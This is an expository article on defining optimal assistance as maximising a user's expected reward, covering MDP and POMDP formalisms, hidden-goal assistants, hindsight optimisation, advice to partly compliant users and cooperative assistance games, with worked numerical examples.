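# Assistance as maximising the user's expected reward: the definition and its limits

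## Users, assistants and the formula for the best assistance

In computing and robotics, an assistant is a system that acts alongside a person to help them with a task. Examples include recommendation engines, autocorrect, menus that reorder themselves and robots that help with eating. Designers measure the success of these systems in different ways, such as counting clicks on recommended items or timing a task, which makes results hard to compare. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, proposed a common definition in which the best assistant is the one whose behaviour gives the user the highest expected sum of rewards. Researchers in decision theory, robotics and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) had already used closely related definitions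 for more than a decade.

The definition involves a user, an assistant and a task. The task, such as a document or a set of folders, changes only when the user or the assistant acts on it. The two take turns. The user looks at the task and acts, then the assistant observes what has changed and acts.

### An assistant that opens folders

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, tested an assistant that helps a user save a file to the right folder in a tree of 226 folders. Without help, the user clicks through the tree from wherever the dialogue box opens. The assistant picks three folders, opens the box at the first and offers the other two as shortcuts. If the first folder is right, the user needs no clicks to reach it, and taking a shortcut takes one click. If none of the three helps, the user navigates by hand while the assistant revises its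 suggestions after every click.

On a log of 810 requests to open or save a file, the average was 1.23 clicks with this assistant and 1.37 with an older predictor, which guessed once and considered only folders near those already used. Revising the guesses without considering all folders gave 1.34, and considering all folders without revising the guesses gave 1.32. The older predictor's developers had put the Windows default at 2.6. The test simulated a user who took every suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise navigated perfectly. Real people overlook things, so the figures don't measure clicks saved in an office.

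### States, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which in this example is the open folder and the three suggestions on the screen. An *action* is something an agent can do. The user can click a suggestion or some other folder, and the assistant can choose which three folders to suggest. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything earlier, so if the past does matter, the modeller has to include it in the state.

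A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each situation or history. It can include mistakes. For example, Gori and colleagues model a person who steers a cursor towards a target with probability 1 − ε and away from it with probability ε.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step is for someone, and a reward function assigns these numbers. Costs are negative rewards. Fern and colleagues set the reward at minus the number of clicks; other designers reward typing speed, or penalise errors and fatigue. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole interaction. Summing changes what counts as good help, because an assistant that weighs only the next step will never ask a question, which takes effort now and helps only later. Gori and colleagues criticise the mixed-initiative interfaces that Eric Horvitz described in 1999 for this, because they computed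 expected utility from immediate costs and benefits.

Many authors also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three clicks in a row with a reward of −1 each add up to −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 instead of −3. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an interaction has no fixed end, and it reflects people's usual preference for earlier rewards. Gori and colleagues leave γ out of their notation and treat it as part of the reward, which is simpler but makes it easy to overlook whose impatience γ represents.

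### What the assistant cannot see

The folder assistant observes every click and the whole tree, but not which folder the user has in mind. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases, where the agent receives observations that depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. Fern and colleagues use a special case, the hidden-goal MDP, in which only the user's goal is hidden.

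The usual symbol for the hidden quantity that fixes which reward function the user has is θ, the *reward parameter*. It can be as small as one folder's name. In the building game Minecraft, where Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant, θ is the complete plan of the house that the user wants to build. The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over θ and whatever else it cannot observe. It revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

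new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a user with this θ would act as this user just did

The last factor is the *user model*, the assistant's assumption about how a user with a given θ acts. The assistant needs this assumption to infer anything about θ from a click.

Suppose the user wants Invoices, Photos or Recipes, and the assistant's belief assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each is two clicks below a common folder, in a separate branch. The assistant can open the common folder, which always leaves two clicks, or jump straight to one of the three. A correct jump leaves no clicks, and a wrong one leaves four, two up and two down. Jumping to Invoices, the most likely target, therefore leaves an expected 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 clicks, so opening the common folder is better.

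Now suppose the user first types a file name that begins with a date. According to the user model, people heading for Invoices do this with probability 0.6 and those heading elsewhere with probability 0.2. The belief in Invoices rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.06), or two thirds. The expected number of clicks with the jump falls to 1.33, so jumping is now better.

The same pattern appears in robotics. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) treats the morsel that a person wants from a plate as the hidden state of a POMDP. While the goal is uncertain, the robot favours movements that help with many goals, and it commits to one morsel as its estimate of the goal becomes more certain. Most earlier methods first predicted a single goal and gave little help until the prediction reached high confidence.

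### The definition

Gori and colleagues write π_U for the user's policy and π_A for the assistant's. They define the user return as

J_U(π_U, π_A) = E[ Σ_k r_U,k ]

and the best assistance as

π* = argmax over π_A of J_U(π_U, π_A).

In the first line, r_U,k is the reward the user receives at step k, and Σ_k adds these rewards up over the interaction. The total can vary between interactions because the user may make mistakes and the world may respond randomly. E therefore averages the total over all the ways the interaction could go, weighting each by its probability when the user follows π_U and the assistant follows π_A. In the second line, "argmax" gives the policy that achieves the highest value, rather than the value itself, and several policies may tie.

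In the three-folder example, always opening the common folder has a user return of −2, and always jumping to Invoices has a return of −2.4. A third policy jumps to Invoices after a dated file name and opens the common folder otherwise. Dated names turn up 36% of the time, so its return is 0.36 × (−1.33) + 0.64 × (−2) = −1.76, which is the best this assistant can do. The right action depends on what the assistant has observed so far, so the formula ranks whole policies rather than single actions.

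The average is also over goals, as Laidlaw and colleagues make explicit. In their version, which includes γ, θ and the starting state are drawn at random from a known distribution before the interaction begins. "Best" therefore means best on average across the goals that users bring. Someone who gives a photo a dated name ends up in Invoices and needs four clicks instead of the two needed from the common folder. In the example, the best policy does worse than the cautious one in this way on 12% of occasions.

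The user's policy π_U stays fixed throughout, so a user who never looks at shortcuts is assumed never to start. The argmax ranges over π_A alone, so π* is the best assistance for this π_U, and a different user may call for a different assistant. The user also doesn't have to be competent. Fern and colleagues, who also make the user's policy part of the problem, remark that it "need not be optimal in any sense". *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) adopts the same arrangement from earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, in which a problem consists of an environment and a user policy, and a solution is an assistant policy with the highest expected reward.

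The formula also takes the user's reward as given. In the folder study, the researchers set it at one point lost per click. That is a sensible choice, but not the only possible one. Someone who would rather click five times than have a tax return end up among the holiday photos has a different reward function, and the assistant with the fewest clicks may not be the best one for them.

### Three ways to lack access to the reward

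Gori and colleagues note that the assistant usually cannot access r_U,k, the reward it is supposed to maximise. Training the assistant in advance can partly solve this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues sample a goal from a collection of houses, let a simulated user build towards it and compute the reward from the known goal. The training algorithm uses this reward, but the assistant's policy receives only the history of states and actions. After training, the assistant follows this policy without needing the reward. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated users and goals resemble the real ones.

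The phrase "no access to the reward" also covers three different situations, which call for different remedies.

The assistant may never observe the user's rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies a user who sees a hidden state of the world and an assistant that sees only the user's actions, with both working for the same reward. Such an assistant cannot learn by trying actions and observing the reward. It can learn about the reward only from the user's actions, which it must interpret through a user model.

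In other settings, the assistant observes the reward but does not know the function that produced it. *ASHA* (2022) describes an interface for people who control a robot through eye gaze or a brain implant. After each attempt, the user presses a button to mark success or failure, and the interface learns from this feedback. It does not observe which task the user wanted, and the task may change between attempts, so a movement that succeeds once may fail the next time.

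The user may not know the reward function either. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) drops the assumption that people can find their own reward function by introspection. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give the user options with unknown payoffs, much like slot machines, and the user learns which are good by trying them. The assistant sees the choices but not the payoffs. This is the hardest case for an assistant that learns from behaviour, because some early choices are experiments and reveal no settled preference. Asking the user does not help much, because the user does not know yet.

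### Four models and four views

Gori and colleagues sort the available decision models by how many agents decide, how much they observe and whether they share a reward.

| Model | Agents | Observation | Reward | The folder case in this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP (Markov decision process) | one | full | one | The assistant knows the target folder; the user's clicks are part of how the world responds |
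| POMDP (partially observable MDP) | one | partial | one | As above, but the target is hidden and the assistant keeps a belief about it |
| Dec-POMDP (decentralised POMDP) | several | partial, different for each | shared | User and assistant both choose policies, and both aim to save the user clicks |
| POSG (partially observable stochastic game) | several | partial, different for each | one for each agent | As above, but the assistant may also count something else, such as the cost of interrupting |

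The POSG is the most general of the four models. A POSG whose agents all have the same reward is a Dec-POMDP, a Dec-POMDP with a single agent is a POMDP, and a POMDP whose agent observes the full state is an MDP. More general models take more computation to solve, and the amount rises steeply once several agents with different information must choose policies. An *assistance game* is a shared-reward model with two players, in which only the user knows the reward's parameter. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines its version as a two-player Dec-POMDP.

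The formula does not determine which of these models to use. With π_U fixed, it defines a single-agent problem, but Gori and colleagues say it suits a Dec-POMDP and then adopt the POSG. The literature is similarly divided into four views.

On the first view, the assistant should give the *best response* to the user as they are, which is the policy that does best given a fixed user policy π_U. Fern and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues take this approach.

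The second approach treats the user and assistant as a team that chooses both policies together. Papers from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) take it.

The third gives the assistant its own reward function. Gori and colleagues allow this, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) gives the assistant a separate reward and discount factor.

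The fourth approach does not estimate the user's reward. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) and later *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describe assistants that try to increase the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence which future states occur.

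## First view: the best response to the user as they are

The literal reading of the definition takes π_U as given. This fits the designer's situation, because the designer chooses only π_A. Users have habits, skills and blind spots before they start using the assistant, and few will study a manual to get help with saving a file.

The argument is strongest where nobody can expect the user to change. Fern and colleagues describe COACH, an earlier system that prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. Its model had a single goal, and the only thing hidden from the system was how responsive the person was to prompts. A plan that relies on both the person and the system acting ideally would be useless here, because the person will forget their part of it.

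A best response also has an expected return at least as high as that of no assistance, if the assistant can choose to do nothing and that choice leaves users as they would be on their own. This holds for clumsy and irrational users too. The assistant must have the right π_U, though, since one that misjudges the user may choose a policy that does harm.

### The user as part of the environment

With π_U fixed, the user becomes one more part of the world that responds partly by chance. Suppose for the moment that the assistant knows θ. It acts and changes the state from s to s′. The user then acts with the probabilities in π_U and changes the state again, to s″. For the assistant, these two changes amount to a single transition:

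P(s″ | s, a_A) = Σ_{s′} Σ_{a_U} T(s′ | s, a_A) · π_U(a_U | s′, θ) · T(s″ | s′, a_U)

a_A is the assistant's action, a_U is the user's action, and T is the transition function of the task alone. Each product is the probability of one route from s to s″, and the sums add the probabilities of all the routes. The result is an ordinary MDP in which only the assistant makes choices.

In practice θ is hidden, so the modeller adds it to the state, which becomes the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ, and θ stays the same until the interaction ends. This is a POMDP in which the user's actions serve as observations. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states it compactly, with the user's policy π_U as the observation distribution. The assistant uses π_U both to predict how the user will respond to help and to infer θ from each response, so an error in π_U degrades both.

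The working formula for this view is

π* = argmax over π_A of E_{θ∼b}[ J_U^θ(π_U^θ, π_A) ]

where b is the assistant's belief, π_U^θ is the policy that the user model assigns to a user with reward parameter θ, and J_U^θ is that user's return. After every observation the assistant updates b and solves the same problem for the steps that remain. Gori and colleagues also reduce their more general game to a single-agent problem when the user's policy is known, but there the assistant maximises its own reward. The two problems coincide only if that reward is the user's.

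An earlier version of the model, which Fern and colleagues published in 2006, shows how the user's effort enters the calculation. The assistant may act several times in a row, and it ends its turn by doing nothing, which lets the user act. The cost of doing nothing is the expected cost of the user's next action, so the assistant should intervene only when intervening has a lower expected cost to the user.

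All this assumes that the assistant knows the possible goals, the user's policy and how the task responds to actions. Fern and colleagues drop the assumption that it knows the user's policy. Their assistant starts with a model of a nearly rational user, who is more likely to choose an action the better it serves the goal, and updates this model after each episode to fit the person's actual choices. The designer still has to list the possible goals, because the assistant never observes a goal and cannot easily discover one that is missing from the list.

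### Jumping, waiting and offering

Suppose a user is four steps away from the file they want. If the assistant jumps to the right file, it saves the user all four steps. A wrong jump adds two steps. The assistant can also wait while the user takes one step, which reveals the goal, and then jump over the remaining three.

Let p be the assistant's belief that its best guess is right. Jumping is worth

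4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

steps on average. This is more than zero if p is above 1/3, so from there on jumping beats leaving the user alone. But waiting is worth 3, and 6p − 2 exceeds 3 only if p is above 5/6. At p = 0.5, a jump saves one step on average and waiting saves three. A designer who only checks whether help is better than no help will build an assistant that interrupts too early over the whole range from 1/3 to 5/6.

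The comparison changes if the user can ignore the help. Suppose the assistant only displays a shortcut. If the shortcut is right, the user takes it and saves four steps. If it is wrong, the user carries on as before, and their next step reveals the goal, so the assistant can still save them three. The offer is worth 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is more than waiting whenever p is above zero. The assistant should therefore always guess if a wrong guess does the user no harm and takes none of their attention.

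### How hard the problem is

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the best policy in the file example, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general case. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) shows that, in a hidden-goal MDP, deciding whether any assistant policy achieves a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

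This is true even if the task itself involves no chance, which is surprising because general POMDPs without chance belong to an easier class. The difficulty comes from the user, whose random choices can have the same effect as randomness in the world. The proof, given in full in the 2014 article, encodes a logical formula as an assistance problem. The user secretly picks one clause of the formula as the goal and sets half of the variables by coin toss. The assistant sets the other half and earns a reward if the clause comes out true. The user's actions reveal nothing about the clause until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since people who look for a file or cook a meal usually reveal their goal early.

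They therefore also study a restricted class, helper-action MDPs, in which the assistant can only make offers like the shortcut above. The user is competent without help, accepts every offer that suits the goal and ignores the others without penalty. Each accepted offer earns a reward of 1. Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a very simple rule has a strong guarantee in this class.

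The rule is to offer whatever suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighting each goal by its initial probability, without looking ahead. Each time the user refuses an offer and does something else, at least half of the remaining probability is ruled out. If the offer suited at least half, the refusal rules out the goals it suited. If it suited less than half, the action the user took instead also suits less than half, because it suits no more than the offer did, and only the goals that action suits remain possible.

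After n refusals, at most 2^(−n) of the probability is left. The true goal is always part of what is left, so if its initial probability was P(θ), the user refuses at most log₂(1/P(θ)) times. The average of this bound over all goals is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of the assistant's initial uncertainty. With 226 equally likely goals, log₂ 226 is about 7.8, so the assistant makes at most seven unwanted offers, however long the task takes. No other rule can do much better in every case. If the goals are equally likely leaves of a binary tree, any assistant guesses wrong at half of the forks on average, so its average number of wrong guesses is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

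If the user has exactly one acceptable action for each goal in each state, the rule is optimal. If the assistant starts from the wrong goal probabilities, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed distribution is from the true one. These results assume that the user can manage alone and never turns down useful help.

### Planning as if the goal were about to come out

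Where wrong help does have a cost, designers mostly fall back on approximations. The most common one is known as *hindsight optimisation* or QMDP. For each possible θ, the assistant computes Q_θ(a), the expected return if it takes action a now and then acts optimally with full knowledge of θ. It weights these values by its belief,

Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(a),

and takes the action with the highest total. The calculation only requires the solution of one ordinary MDP per goal. It amounts to planning as if the goal were going to come out right after the next action, whatever that action is.

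This happens to be true in the file example, because the user's next step reveals the goal. The method assigns a value of 3 to waiting and 6p − 2 to jumping, which gives the correct threshold of 5/6.

In a variant of the example, the user's first step leads to a folder common to all candidates, so only the second step reveals the goal. The assistant can also ask a question, which takes the user half a step of effort to answer. The user answers and takes the next step as usual, and the assistant then jumps over the remaining three, so asking is worth 2.5. Waiting is worth only 2, because the user must take two steps before the goal is clear. At p = 0.5 a jump is worth 1, so the assistant should ask.

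An assistant that uses the hindsight calculation will wait. The calculation assumes the goal is known after one step, so it still values waiting at 3 and values asking at 2.5. For every possible file, asking and then helping perfectly is exactly half a step worse than staying silent and then helping perfectly. The calculation leaves out the benefit of the answer, so the assistant will not accept even a small loss to get information. It can also wait too long. At p = 0.8 the best choice is to jump, which is worth 2.8, but the assistant keeps waiting for a saving of 3 that it will not get.

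In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) used the method for a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. The method does not plan actions to gather information, but they had good reasons to accept this limitation. The user provides input all the time, so the robot gains information without seeking it. A robot that kept questioning the user, or pushed against them to see how they react, would be irritating. The arm also has to respond at once, which rules out slower planning. The longer 2017 paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, concedes that the approximation performs poorly where the assistant does need to gather information.

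The blind spot matters more when an assistant could save an hour of work by asking a question. Fern and colleagues didn't test asking questions in their experiments, but expect a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle it.

### Doors, recipes and a robot arm

Fern and colleagues tested short-sighted rules on people as well as on the log of folder requests. Twelve computer science students played two games. In one, the player crosses a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and must open a door to leave each cell. The assistant tries to open the right door in advance. In the other, the player prepares one of eight dishes. The assistant can fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but it can't pour them or put them back.

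The experiments compared two ways of valuing an action. The *full-help* rule is the hindsight calculation, in which the assistant knows the goal and helps perfectly from the next step on. Under the *one-help* rule, the assistant acts once and the user then finishes alone. In the original file example, the one-help rule values waiting at zero, and an assistant using it would jump as soon as p passes 1/3. With the full-help rule, it would wait until p passes 5/6.

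| Game | Rule | User actions without help | User actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | one-help | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | full-help | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | one-help | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | full-help | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures for playing without help are calculated for a perfect player. Real players would have needed more actions on their own, so the savings are probably underestimates. In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Most of the remaining 22% comes from the first door, which the player always has to open.

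In the kitchen, the full-help assistant tended to do nothing until one recipe was much more likely than the others. The one-help assistant stepped in sooner and saved more. According to the reasoning in the file example, it should have stepped in too soon, but mistakes probably did little harm in this game because the designers didn't let the assistant pour, which can't be undone. The difference is suggestive at best, because there were only twelve players and their results varied widely.

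Looking further ahead helped little. In simulations of the door game, a search three steps deep raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, the same search gained less than one percentage point. The simulated players followed the same policies that the search used to predict them, which should have favoured the search. Short-sighted rules did well here because the players' ordinary actions quickly revealed their goals, which is also why such rules do well in the theory.

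The door game also supports the case for taking users as they are. Some players stuck to a favourite path whatever the assistant did. When that path was a detour, the assistant still saved them about half of their actions. In a survey afterwards, players said they liked this tolerance.

Javdani and colleagues compared the hindsight method with an older method, which predicts a single goal and gives more help as the robot's hand approaches it. Ten people with experience in robotics tried both, using two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block or a cup. The robot inferred the goal only from the user's inputs and ignored its own movements. Otherwise, if it had moved towards the canteen, it would have taken its own movement as evidence that the user wanted the canteen and become ever more certain.

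The hindsight method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input, in the statistical sense. Yet participants leaned towards the older method, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the older method) to 7 (the hindsight method). With ten people this is only a tendency, but it runs against the expectation that people prefer the faster system. Participants felt more in control with the older method, and one complained that the hindsight method seemed to have a mind of its own.

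Javdani and colleagues had partly anticipated the wish for control by including a penalty in their cost function when the robot departed from the user's command. The penalty seems to have been too small for some people, or of the wrong kind. If so, the robot's behaviour was a good response to a reward that was not quite the user's. They propose adjusting the cost function and learning it separately for each person.

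The user model also had a weakness, because it describes a person who steers as if there were no assistance, and several participants steered differently. Some learned to let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while others fought it. A policy that is optimal for a fixed π_U may no longer be optimal once the user adapts.

### When good advice makes things worse

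Many assistants can only make suggestions. If such an assistant suggests the best action for the task and leaves the rest to the user, the user can end up worse off than with no advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show this with a small example in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

A user comes to a fork. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second fork, where right yields +1 and left yields −1. The best policy is to go right twice, for a return of 1. An inexperienced user always goes left at the first fork. If they reached the second fork, they would choose at random and get 0 on average.

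The assistant recommends going right at both forks, and the user accepts each recommendation with probability α. There are two cases at the first fork:

- With probability 1 − α, the user ignores the advice, goes left and gets 0.5. This contributes (1 − α)/2.
- With probability α, the user goes right and faces the next fork. There they accept the advice with probability α and get +1, or else choose at random and get 0 on average. This contributes α × α = α².

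The expected return is therefore (1 − α)/2 + α². Subtracting the 0.5 that the user gets alone leaves α(α − ½), which is negative for every α between 0 and ½. The loss is greatest at α = ¼, where the return falls to about 0.44. Each recommendation is correct, but together they lead the user to a place where the user needs the assistant but doesn't listen to it.

The remedy is to plan for how the user will respond to advice. Dieckow and Murena replace the task's transition function with one that describes what happens after a suggestion. With probability α the user follows the suggestion, and otherwise they act on their own policy, π_U. The optimal policy for this modified MDP gives the best advice for this user. In the example, the assistant should recommend going right at the first fork only if α is above ½, and left otherwise. If α and π_U are correct, the best advice never leaves the user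 worse off than they would be alone, because the assistant can always recommend what the user would have done anyway.

When α and π_U are unknown, the assistant can keep a belief about them. At each step, Dieckow and Murena's algorithm draws a few possible users from this belief, computes the best advice for each and picks a suggestion at random from the results. The assistant then updates its belief based on the user's response. Like the hindsight calculation, the algorithm never makes a suggestion just to see how the user reacts, because it treats each sampled user as fully known.

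The experiments used simulated users who cross a grid to reach a target, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Landmarks along the way attract or repel the users. Across 20 randomly generated sets of these preferences, advice tailored to a known user gave higher and steadier returns than advice that was optimal for the task, especially when users rarely accepted it. In a grid with strongly repellent zones, the assistant that had to learn about the user did as well as one given full information, as long as α was 0.3 or less. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated its influence. When acceptance declined over time and the assistant could stay silent, it made suggestions only in the states where they mattered most.

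No humans took part, and the grid doesn't show whether a user avoids a landmark by mistake or because they dislike being there. The score counts only the target and the number of steps, so it is a fair measure of the user's return if the avoidance is a mistake, but it omits part of what they care about if they dislike the landmark.

### Advice that people only partly follow

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already studied the same problem in operations management. In their model, the policy that people end up following is a mixture,

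π_eff = α · π_alg + (1 − α) · π_base,

where π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is current practice and α is the degree to which people adhere to the advice.

One of their examples resembles a doctor advised to use an unfamiliar treatment. Current practice leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The recommended route leads to the same state and gives an extra 0.1 on the way, but if the doctor falls back on habit at one point along it, the result is a state that gives −1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is 0.5 for current practice and 0.55 for perfect adherence to the advice. If the doctor follows the advice half of the time, the return drops to 0.275. The advice does worse than current practice at any adherence below 95%.

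Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, no level of adherence short of 100% makes advice safe, although the fork example may suggest that it is enough for people to follow advice most of the time. For any such level and any size of loss, there is a problem in which advising the optimal policy for the task leaves people worse off than current practice by at least that amount. The proof uses the doctor example with a discount factor close to 1, so that the consequences of a single lapse last almost for ever.

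The best recommendation for a given α is easy to compute, since the problem again reduces to an ordinary MDP. The same advice is optimal whether people decide at random each time or deviate in the most damaging way, provided that they follow the advice at least to the degree α. The random case assumes that each decision is independent of the last. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open what is optimal when adherence persists over time, as with a doctor who either trusts the system throughout or never does. An early refusal would then be good evidence of later ones.

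Partial adherence is common in practice. In one field experiment, merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, where the algorithm had little past data. In Alibaba's warehouses, workers sometimes packed an order into a smaller box than the one recommended because they could see that the contents would fold. A model in which people deviate at random leaves out such cases, where the user refuses because they know something the assistant does not.

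The warehouses also provide some evidence that advice works better when it fits the people who receive it. Researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where they expected workers to overrule the algorithm. Deviations from the recommendations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Fitting the advice to the user can only raise the return up to a limit, though. If the inexperienced user at the fork accepts advice 80% of the time, the best possible advice brings a return of 0.74. If the same user had learned to go right at both forks, they would get 1 without any advice, but no choice of π_A can bring the return to 1 while π_U stays as it is.

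## Second view: user and assistant as a team with one shared reward

The second view varies both policies, so it can also count what the user at the fork would gain by learning the route. It looks for the *team optimum*, the pair with the highest user return:

(π_U*, π_A*) = argmax over π_U and π_A of J_U(π_U, π_A)

A small game shows the difference. The user and the assistant each choose a or b without seeing the other's choice. The reward is 1 if both choose a, 2 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. If the user always chooses a, the assistant's best response is also a, and the reward is 1. At the team optimum, both choose b and the reward is 2.

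If only one party switches from a to b, they earn nothing. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, which means that neither party can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same. If the user plays b with probability q, the assistant earns 1 − q on average by playing a and 2q by playing b, so it should play b only if q is above 1/3.

The team optimum is never lower than the return from the assistant's best response to the user's present policy, since the team could keep that policy. But the optimum describes what the pair could achieve together, and the designer controls only the assistant. The case for this view therefore depends on whether users adapt to the assistant in a helpful way.

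People who know that an assistant is learning from them can make their wishes clear, and they have a reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of teaching an assistant to make coffee. Making a cup as quickly as possible while the assistant watches is a poor way to teach it. A better teacher shows it where the spare coffee is and explains what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. The assistant's objective is the user's reward throughout, and it learns from the lesson what that reward is, so it should not end up wanting coffee itself.

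### Why two planners are harder than one

The general model for such teams is the Dec-POMDP, in which the agents share one reward function but each sees only its own observations. The transition probabilities depend on the agents' combined actions. Each agent's policy maps its observation history to an action, and a solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

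*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) establishes how hard it is to decide whether any set of policies earns at least a given reward within a given number of steps. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for an MDP, PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, and NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents.

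NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. There is a proof that no algorithm can solve these in polynomial time, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems is also very unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out. Solving a Dec-POMDP probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

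The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square floor so that neighbouring tiles always match. Two agents each learn one randomly chosen position on the floor, but not the other's, and must name the tile that belongs there. They lose a point if their answers could not be part of the same correct floor, for example because the positions are adjacent and the tiles clash. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete and correct plan of the floor, so finding the best policies is as hard as finding the plan. The floor can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle.

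*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarise its past in one probability distribution. Two agents who have seen different things have different beliefs, and each must also allow for what the other may have seen. If they make all their observations public, the problem becomes a POMDP again. Other special structure can also make the problem easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of problems whose difficulty lies between NEXP and P, including some where the agents' observations are independent.

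### From two players to one coordinator

Assistance games have a structure that helps a great deal. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both players see the state of the task and each other's actions, and both know the initial probabilities of the possible goals. The only private information is θ, which the user learns at the start and which never changes. This makes it possible to replace the two players by an imaginary coordinator who plans for both of them:

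1. The coordinator sees what both players see, but not θ, and keeps a belief about θ.
2. At each step, it gives the assistant an action and the user a rule that names an action for every possible θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich".
3. The user looks up their own θ in the rule and takes the corresponding action.
4. The coordinator sees this action and rules out every θ for which the rule names a different one. The probabilities of the remaining θ rise in proportion.
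5. The task moves to its next state, and the coordinator plans the next step with the new belief.

The coordinator is a single agent that does not see θ, so it faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same return, so its best policy gives the team optimum. It also follows that the assistant needs to remember only its current belief about θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would have to treat each agent's entire history of private observations as hidden, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

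The rule in step 2 serves as the user model, but here the coordinator chooses it, because some rules reveal more than others. The belief is correct only if the user follows the chosen rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both parties in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", but they think the solution could help train people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent parties would arrive at matching policies.

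### Paperclips and staples

Another of their examples shows why users should not act as if they were alone. A paperclip is worth θ to a user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user first makes two items in any combination. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Users who ignore the assistant make two of whichever item they value more. If θ is 0.49, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this user, for a total of 46.9. If the user makes one item of each kind instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the assistant infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, so the total rises to 51.

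Every user with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) gains by doing the same. The assistant's conclusion is still right when they all do it, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Acting as if alone is not a best response to an assistant that expects it, so it cannot be part of a team optimum in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is only from 69 to about 69.3, because most users have a clear preference and show it even when they act as if alone.

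Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a user who steers a robot across a map before the robot continues by itself. A user who acts as if alone heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A user who wants to teach also visits other good areas. Across 500 randomly generated reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations.

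Teaching worked best when the robot expected a user who makes some mistakes. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from what the user does. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path, and the user cannot show the robot which one is right.

### A faster way to find the team optimum

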